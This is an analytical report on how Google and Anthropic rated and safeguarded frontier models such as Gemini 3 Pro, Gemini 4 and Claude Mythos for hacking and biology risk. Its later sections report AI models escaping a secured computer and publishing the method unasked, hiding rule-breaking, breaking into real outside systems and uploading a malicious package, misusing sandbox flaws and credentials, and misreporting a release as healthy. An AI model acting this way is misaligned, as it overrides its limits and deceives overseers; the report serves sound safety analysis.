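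Google had expected the older challenges to become too easy, so it commissioned 13 harder ones that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google took this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below the CCL. Outside testers also found that the model still struggled with hard tasks, although it was faster than people at some well-defined ones.

Differences in testing make the rise from six to 11 an imperfect measure of progress. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in many attempts, as OpenAI does with its CTF challenges. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 200. Gemini 3 Pro was also allowed more steps per attempt and had extra tools, including web search.

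Google acknowledges that these differences rule out a strict comparison and says it would rather measure the newest model accurately than keep conditions constant. That is the right priority for assigning a tier, because holding back tools to keep the comparison with Gemini 2.5 fair could have hidden an ability that attackers would find.

More seriously, neither set of challenges shows how far Gemini 3 Pro was from the CCL. It scored close to the maximum on the older challenges and zero on the newer ones. A model that fails at the first stage of all 13 attacks gets the same zero as one that fails only at the last stage, though the second might be able to complete several after a single update. Partial scores for each stage would have given a better indication of the distance, which Google has to judge after an alert.

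Google kept its cyber safeguards in place for the release even though the model had not reached the CCL. It used training and filters to stop the model from giving concrete help with attacks, while still allowing educational work, defensive work, and general questions whose answers are easy to find online. Red teams tested these safeguards, and Google concluded that the safeguards substantially reduced the risk. It did not publish how often the red teams got past them.

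Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) presents it as the next iteration of the Gemini 3 series. According to ConductAtlas' summary of the card, also titled *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the model had stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro and reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. Google again kept its safeguards in place. The formal result was the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

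### An alert that disappeared

In biology and the other CBRN areas, the alert did not carry over from one generation to the next. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, was the first Gemini model to reach the CBRN alert threshold. At first Google could not rule out that it had also reached the CCL. In such cases Google adds safeguards as though the model might be at the CCL, much as OpenAI does with its precautionary ratings. After further analysis, Google concluded that Deep Think was below the CCL.

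Gemini 3 Pro then stayed below the alert threshold, although it was not weaker in the published tests. It did significantly better on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, with a notable gain over Deep Think on the cloning questions. Its score on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories did not change significantly. In September 2025, between the two assessments, Google had revised its framework to weigh the additional harm a model would do in the real world instead of focusing mainly on the model's abilities. Google described the new version as better calibrated to that harm.

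The change made sense because multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to whether a novice could make a weapon, since laboratory work depends heavily on skills that are hard to write down. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time and rarely gave them information that wasn't already on the web. Outside testers found some benefit for people with technical training, but little benefit, and sometimes a negative effect, for those with less. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work with or without help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

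Still, the alert went away after Google changed its method, not because the models had become less capable. Without Deep Think's result under the revised method, an outsider can't tell whether the old alert was a false alarm or the new threshold was too lenient. Google did keep its CBRN safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro. In April 2026 it also added the CBRN TCL, which covers models that could help cause significant but less than severe harm. This restored a lower threshold, but one based on harm rather than on how soon a model might reach the CCL.

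### Time to prepare, or room to postpone

The main argument for an alert stage is that safeguards take time to build, which is also the reason for OpenAI's early start on them. Google's hacking safeguards were already in use while its models were still failing the end-to-end attacks. A mistaken early alert also places relatively little burden on Google, because it doesn't commit the company to everything that a CCL requires.

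But an alert is most informative the first time a line of models reaches the threshold. After that, it can't distinguish a model just over the threshold from one just short of the CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had the same cybersecurity status, even though Google found a marked improvement from the first to the second and a further one in the third. For such models, the assessment depends entirely on the closer analysis, which requires much more judgment.

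UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, thinks the argument that a system is too weak to be dangerous is good when the system's capabilities are low enough, but that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. By that standard, Gemini 3 Pro's result of zero out of 13 was useful evidence about that model, but it would be a weak reason to keep a stronger successor below the CCL without testing it again.

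Google can raise an alert threshold, but doing so does not change the CCL, and a new frontier model still normally gets a full assessment before release. This limits Google's ability to put off the higher tier by repeatedly raising the threshold when it is under pressure to release. However, with a higher threshold, Google would start the closer analysis later and have less time to build safeguards, so a fast-improving model might reach the CCL before they were ready.

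Google can also have legitimate reasons to raise an alert threshold. If an alert goes off for a model plainly far from the CCL, the threshold was too low, and staff who face constant false alarms may stop taking them seriously. But Google itself decides what counts as far. The framework gives no number for the cyber alert threshold and does not require Google to announce changes to it. If Google published each model's results against both the old and the new threshold, outsiders could at least see whether a model fell below the threshold because Google had raised it.

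The record so far only partly supports the objection. In cybersecurity, the alert stayed on for Gemini 3 Pro under the revised framework. A revision of the whole framework, rather than the clause about response plans, turned off the CBRN alert. Such revisions deserve more attention than the clause because they can change the CCLs as well as the alerts. They can also go largely unnoticed. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that version 3.1, which introduced the TCLs, was the only update Google published without a press release.

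### Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages. At the start of October 2026, it gave the model to a select group of cyber defenders through its trusted-access scheme, the Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). According to Google, Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. On 13 October, the company opened access to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

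The table of contents of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists assessments against the CCL for cybersecurity and against both the CCL and the new TCL for CBRN. It also lists outside testing in both areas and tests of how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. The headings do not include the ratings for cybersecurity or CBRN. According to the headings, Google saw no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

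Neither Argon's general release nor its safeguards show whether it had reached a cyber or CBRN CCL. Under the framework, Google could release a model that was below the CCLs, or one that had reached a CCL if a safety case supported the release and the governance body accepted the remaining risk. Google also put safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not reached any CCL.

Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called its cybersecurity abilities state of the art. It scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026). OpenAI had reported 71.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, though the two companies may have run the test differently. Google at first gave only vetted defenders access to Carbon. As of 23 November, Google's list of model cards had no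 entry for it.

The framework has an exception for small, private releases of this kind. Google may skip the full assessment if the governance body finds, supported by a safety case, that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a CCL. A developer can therefore give selected users a very capable model before settling its tier. Google may still have done the full assessment for Carbon, but because of this exception, the restricted release is not evidence of a rating.

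## Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

Six months before Google gave Gemini 4 to selected defenders, Anthropic released a model in much the same way, although its Responsible Scaling Policy had no tier for hacking. On 7 April 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Anthropic gave access to members of a new defensive programme, which it announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

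According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would be less careful with them. It wanted defenders to find and fix as many flaws as they could before then.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, even for ordinary programming and research, because it still had to develop safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. OpenAI, by contrast, had released GPT-5.3-Codex publicly in February.

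Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the existing safeguards as classifiers that watch for three kinds of use. The first kind, such as making computer worms, is almost never innocent. The second, such as writing exploits, has legitimate purposes but could do great harm. The third, such as looking for flaws, is usually harmless. For the Glasswing partners, the classifiers only monitored use, since blocking it would have hindered their defensive work. In a general release, Anthropic planned to block the first kind and much of the second. It planned to test the new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

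By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members. In October, Anthropic moved the programme's members into one tier of a broader scheme for verified security professionals.

### The hacking tests

The system card compares Mythos Preview mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then.

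| Test | What the model has to do | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve 35 capture-the-flag challenges | 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | Gain at least partial control through known flaws | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| Firefox 147, two most useful flaws removed | The same | 7.6% | 85.2% |

Cybench is a public set of 40 challenges from four hacking competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of them, and Mythos Preview solved each one in all ten attempts. Opus 4.6 also had a perfect score, so the test could not distinguish a model that Anthropic had released to everyone from one it was about to withhold. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had saturated nearly all its tests of this kind, and was considering whether to keep publishing them.

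CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks that each model tried once, still showed a difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The size of the gap depends on which score is used for Opus 4.6. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses 74%, a score taken from a note in a later Anthropic system card. That reduces Mythos Preview's lead from 16 points to nine. Epoch AI also suspected that the best models had essentially saturated CyberGym, partly because about 5% of the task descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw.

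The Firefox test was the most revealing of the three. Opus 4.6 had found crashes in Firefox 147, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, had fixed the underlying flaws in version 148. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 groups and ran five trials from each, 250 in all. In each trial, the model being tested had to judge which flaws were worth pursuing and turn one into a working exploit against the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. It got half marks for partial control and full marks for running code of its own choosing. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox, which limits what an attacker can reach from a compromised page.

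*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports a test in which Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 cases. In the experiment that inspired the test, Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts.

The comparison of 181 with two overstates how general the new skill was, because almost every successful run used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them and repeated the test, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, although it still gained at least partial control in most trials. Opus 4.6 never got beyond partial control in that version. Mythos Preview's choice of the two best flaws still reflects skill, because choosing was part of the task.

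### What the model found in real software

Anthropic had another reason not to rely on benchmarks alone. If a test uses published flaws, a model may succeed because the answer was in its training data. A zero-day avoids this problem because nobody had described the flaw before the model found it. Searching for zero-days is also useful because the software's maintainers can fix any flaws the model finds.

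Carlini and colleagues regularly test models on about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. They give each model one run per entry point and grade the worst crash it causes on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused many minor crashes but only one at the third level and none above it. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

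In the open search, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It also wrote a complete browser exploit that escaped both the browser's and the operating system's sandboxes. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Their result is more direct evidence about misuse than a benchmark score because it suggests that a user no longer needs the skills such an attack used to require.

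In April, outsiders could check only a small part of Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. Maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic could not responsibly publish the rest. It released digital fingerprints of some reports so that it could later prove it already had them. It also hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports, and they gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model. Anthropic extrapolated from that sample to reach its total.

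The number of flaws found is also a weak measure of how far Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models, because it depends on how hard people look. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations together published 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing had also brought a surge in spending on finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same money. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

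The evidence is stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic was also most worried about exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls the jump in exploit development one of the primary reasons for the restricted release. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues were especially concerned that the model could combine the pieces of an exploit into a complete attack. The sceptics have a fair point about finding flaws, but it doesn't undermine the main reason for the restriction.

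### The UK institute's attack simulations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview separately. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each of these tasks isolates a particular skill, so AISI tested whether a model could combine the skills by using "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack that it later ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to carry out the attack, from first exploration to full takeover.

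Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It finished an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway on average, which a count of completed attacks would hide. Google's score of zero out of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro did not indicate how far the model got.

Claude Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still making progress at that point, so a higher limit would probably have raised its scores.

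Both simulations are also easier than a real attack because they have no active defenders, the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, and it starts with access to the network. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks, as it later did for Sol, and could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended ones. The system card also reports that, in outside testing, an early version of the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

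AISI had also tested an early version of the model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" three times. AISI's later comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol lists two completions for GPT-5.5, but a difference of one means little with only ten attempts.

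The two versions help explain a dispute about whether the restriction was justified. Critics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 roughly matched the early version, but that the version the Glasswing partners received was much stronger.

AISI's shorter tasks had become too easy to measure Mythos Preview's abilities. The model solved the six longest on every attempt, even with a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens, and AISI began building simulations with active defences.

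### A policy with no threshold for hacking

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was once a tier system much like OpenAI's. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, and linked them to numbered sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft by anyone other than a state. Anthropic promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place.

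Version 2.2 still set no threshold for hacking. It listed "Cyber Operations" as an ability to investigate, because Anthropic did not yet know where a threshold should lie or whether hacking would need stronger safeguards, given its value to defenders. It suggested considering tiered access or a phased release for models with advanced hacking skills, an approach that Project Glasswing later closely resembled.

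Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the day its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. Explaining the changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Stronger models became available before longer laboratory studies could finish. The company also doubted that it could meet the strictest security standards without government help.

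The biggest change was to Anthropic's promise to pause, which had applied whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following the industry recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

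Version 3.1 still requires Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a good case that their own models are safe, in which case Anthropic must match them. Anthropic may also pause whenever it chooses.

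Every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops. The conditions also require Anthropic to know about rivals' unreleased work, which it concedes it often won't. On the other hand, a promise that a company expects to break has little value, and Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it considers the remaining risk justified.

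The new policy kept capability thresholds but stopped using ASLs to define them. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against all four.

| Threshold in version 3.1 | Anthropic's judgment of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | Hard to be confident either way; applied strong safeguards |
| Significant help with new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Not reached |
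| Opportunities for the model to commit high-stakes sabotage | Applies, as it does to some earlier models |
| Automated research | Not reached, with less confidence than for any earlier model |

None of these thresholds covers people using the model to hack. Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its decision against general release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It instead based the decision on what it had seen the model do. According to Anthropic's summary of the changes, the next two versions of the policy revised a biology threshold and the rules on outside review but did not add a threshold for hacking.

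The tests that could have supported a numerical limit had mostly stopped working, but room for judgment let Anthropic act on evidence that no threshold mentioned. Its restriction was also stricter than anything the policy required. But an outsider cannot tell from this decision what result would lead Anthropic to restrict another model, and nothing in the RSP would have stopped it from releasing this one. OpenAI's written thresholds are vague, but they at least give critics a standard to hold the company to. If OpenAI had developed Mythos Preview, it would have had to explain why a model that built zero-day exploits for major operating systems and browsers did not meet its Critical threshold.

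### Very low risk, but higher than before

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because it considered the model too dangerous, yet the system card says that catastrophic risks "remain low". These judgments are about different dangers. The risk ratings in the card cover weapons, automated research and harmful actions by the model itself. The card's chapter on hacking describes the model's abilities and safeguards but doesn't assign a risk level.

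Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is narrower still. It assesses whether the model might, without being told to, tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. For example, a model that does much of a company's programming could leave hidden weaknesses in the code or distort the results of safety research. The report excludes deliberate misuse by people. It rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

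Anthropic gave Mythos Preview this rating even though it considered the model its best-behaved so far. The system card compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may still put clients in greater danger because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

Anthropic's assessment considers how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. How much people use the model matters as well. In simplified form, the expected number of harmful actions is

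N × p × s

where N is the number of tasks that offer an opportunity, p is the chance that the model attempts harm in one of them, and s is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose that a new model is half as likely as its predecessor to attempt harm, but that its users give it four times as many such tasks and its skill doubles its chance of success. The expected number of harmful actions is then four times as high (4 × ½ × 2). If it was one in a million before, it is now four in a million, which is still very low. These figures are invented, and Anthropic reached its rating by judgment, not by a calculation of this kind.

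Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview more heavily and with less supervision than earlier models, and its hacking skills made it better at getting around restrictions. In one test, a simulated user told an earlier version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions broke a rule and then appeared to hide that they had done so. Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing harmful goals of its own, and had improved its monitoring since Opus 4.6.

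Anthropic justified the low rating partly by comparing Mythos Preview with earlier models. Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had shown no sign of dangerous hidden goals after release, and Anthropic had trained Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way. But the company gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in ability was larger than between previous releases, which made the earlier models' record weaker evidence about the new one.

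The restricted release also helped keep the rating low. Because the model had so few outside users, Anthropic left the risks from outside use out of its assessment, so the rating did not mean that the model would be safe to release to everyone. In August 2026, after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low.

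## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, one model under two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, two months after withholding Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms with identical parameters. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had added safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and was available only to approved users. A US government order took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market from 12 June to 1 July. Anthropic released version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November in the same two forms.

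Anthropic tests Mythos to learn what the underlying model can do, and tests Fable to learn how much of that ability the public can access.

### What Fable blocks

Fable 5's added safeguards are classifiers that screen for four subjects: hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers, and work on building frontier AI models. When a classifier is triggered in one of Anthropic's apps, the app sends the request to the latest Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user. Developers who use Fable through its API get a refusal unless they turn on the fallback.

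Falling back to Opus 4.8 makes it easier to keep the safeguards strict, because users whose requests are blocked still get an answer, and any attackers among them get only the help that Opus 4.8 already offered everyone. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, although the underlying model was far better at developing exploits.

This strictness still hinders legitimate users. Anthropic prioritized broad coverage over precision so that it could launch Fable sooner. It said at launch that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests and trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the burden falls mostly on a few professions. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable blocks exploit writing, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find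 weaknesses) and most biology research tasks. Blocked hacking requests to Fable 5.2 still go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5, even though Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September.

Anthropic has loosened the safeguards since June. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for flaws, and it raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, though still more than Opus 5. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. The drop alone can't confirm that, because a classifier that let through more of the dangerous requests would also block fewer requests.

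### Who can use Mythos

At first, Mythos 5 was available only to Project Glasswing partners, though Anthropic was setting up access for vetted biologists. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the model would also power Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that by November, organisations doing beneficial work could apply through either the Cyber Verification Program or the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anyone with a Claude Enterprise subscription can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the cyber program. This access is narrower than using the model directly, since customers use its skill at finding flaws through a product built for fixing them.

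### Hacking tests from version 5 to 5.2

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still had no threshold for hacking, so these tests informed its choice of safeguards and did not determine a tier.

| Version | Compared with earlier Mythos models | Compared with Opus models |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (June) | Modestly above Mythos Preview | Far above Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Equal to or above Mythos 5 | Well above Opus 5 on almost all tests |
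| Mythos 5.2 (November) | About double Mythos 5.1 on Mozilla's measures of flaw discovery | 89.6% against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 at rediscovering known flaws |

Mythos 5 was a large advance over Opus 4.8 but a small one over Mythos Preview. Because the public had never had access to Mythos Preview, the comparison with Opus 4.8 was the better measure of what a release without safeguards would have added. The comparison with Mythos Preview was more useful for judging how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

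For version 5.1, Anthropic reused several tests from earlier assessments, including the Firefox 147 exploit test and ExploitBench, and reported that Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5 substantially on both. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and reported that it matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in its system card. The model named Mythos therefore isn't always Anthropic's most capable at hacking. Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards are about as robust as Fable 5.1's but enforce the same policy as Opus 5's.

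The November test, CVE Rediscovery, covers 1,829 flaws. Mythos 5.2 missed about 190 of them, and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic tested with its safeguards off, missed about 342. Mythos 5.2's lead looks larger when measured by flaws missed rather than flaws found. But the flaws were already public, so training data may have helped both models.

That problem affects Mozilla's experience less, since its engineers were looking for new flaws in Firefox. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results across their respective scanning campaigns, even though earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler flaws to find. But the campaigns were not a controlled comparison, and Anthropic published his remark as part of the launch.

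### Biology, near the second threshold

Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for new ones CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce experts whose skills are the main barrier to developing such weapons.

Mythos 5's scores on the automated CB-1 tests were close to those of Mythos Preview. On a test of virology questions with images, it scored 0.56, against 0.57 for Mythos Preview and an expert average of 0.221. It scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Mythos Preview had scored 0.81 on the first task, and Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that left out steps worth marks. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, as it had with many earlier models.

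CB-2 was harder to judge. The strongest evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist outscored all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

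Anthropic took the result as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is plausible, but there were only six teams, and all of them used the model. Comparing non-specialists using Mythos 5 with specialists working alone would have tested more directly whether the model can replace an expert.

Another test used unpublished data and involved predicting the behaviour of unfamiliar RNA sequences and designing new ones. Mythos 5 did better than 90% of the 57 skilled human participants at prediction and about as well as Mythos Preview at design.

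In other exercises, five teams used Mythos 5 to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. The model rarely produced ideas that experts considered new, and it sometimes carried out a plan after noticing a flaw in it. Anthropic also could not test the model's designs in a laboratory. Anthropic concluded that the model was near CB-2 but had not reached it, and said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models.

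When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April, the second threshold concerned significant help with new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. By June, it required the model to substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds close to the April wording. Mythos 5 might therefore have crossed the April threshold, but a reader who sees "not reached" for both models could think little had changed.

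Anthropic added biology classifiers to Fable, the public version, regardless of this judgment, because it was concerned about the model's abilities even below CB-2. The classifiers would not stop someone who stole the parameters, though, and Anthropic thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of stealing them. It rated the risk from new weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model.

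In September, Anthropic again placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and below CB-2, with some uncertainty, and kept the same biology safeguards. It reached the same conclusion for Opus 5.5, which had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

Version 5.2 also stayed below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's results from two new 16-hour exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. In all, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above three out of ten for feasibility, and the model still exaggerated how new its ideas were.

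The 15 days can't be compared with the 72.5 days for Mythos 5 because the tasks were different. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below CB-2, but asked what score would have put it above. He also worried that modest gains could add up unnoticed. The fixed description of CB-2 guards against this only if Anthropic can tell from its tests when a model meets that description.

### A disputed rating for AI research

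A model can reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress. For the second criterion, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress because of AI. It decided that Mythos 5 met neither criterion, partly because a review of 886 everyday uses found mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In one case, the model reported a software release as healthy after checking for only one kind of error. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about version 5.1.

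Before the release of version 5.2, METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic kept the model below the threshold.

Mowshowitz disagreed with this decision. He pointed to a later METR report, which estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, just short of a doubling, and possibly by as much as three. Under the precautionary rule that OpenAI applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic would have had trouble keeping Mythos 5.2 below its research threshold.

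### Break-ins during hacking tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judges the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It finds no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

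These incidents led Anthropic to raise its alignment risk rating to low in August, a change it attributed to greater uncertainty. In June, it had rated the risk from Mythos 5 as very low, when it already knew that the model sometimes took reckless actions to finish a task. The incidents were evidence that such behaviour could reach systems outside a test when the test's isolation failed.

An outside tester later saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

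Anthropic also tested for this kind of behaviour more directly. The system card for version 5.1 assesses whether the model attempts hacking outside its task. The card for version 5.2 covers sandbox escapes and the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, much as Mythos 5 had done.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most tests used to assign tiers measure ability, meaning what a model can do when someone wants it to succeed. For misuse, ability matters most, because the attacker supplies the intention. The risk that a model will cause harm without being told to also depends on its tendencies, meaning what it does when it could break a rule without being asked. In the simplified formula used earlier for Mythos Preview, N × p × s, tendency is p, the chance that the model attempts harm, and ability mainly affects s, the chance that the attempt succeeds.

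Anthropic measured one such tendency in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where a model could reach credentials or files it was not supposed to use. Pogorelec reports how often three models used them:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 was more capable at hacking than Mythos 5 but attempted it about one-thirteenth as often when it had the opportunity. If both models' attempts were equally likely to succeed, Mythos 5.2 would need more than 12 times as many opportunities to cause the same number of breaches. Comparing ability alone would have shown only that Mythos 5.2 was more dangerous.

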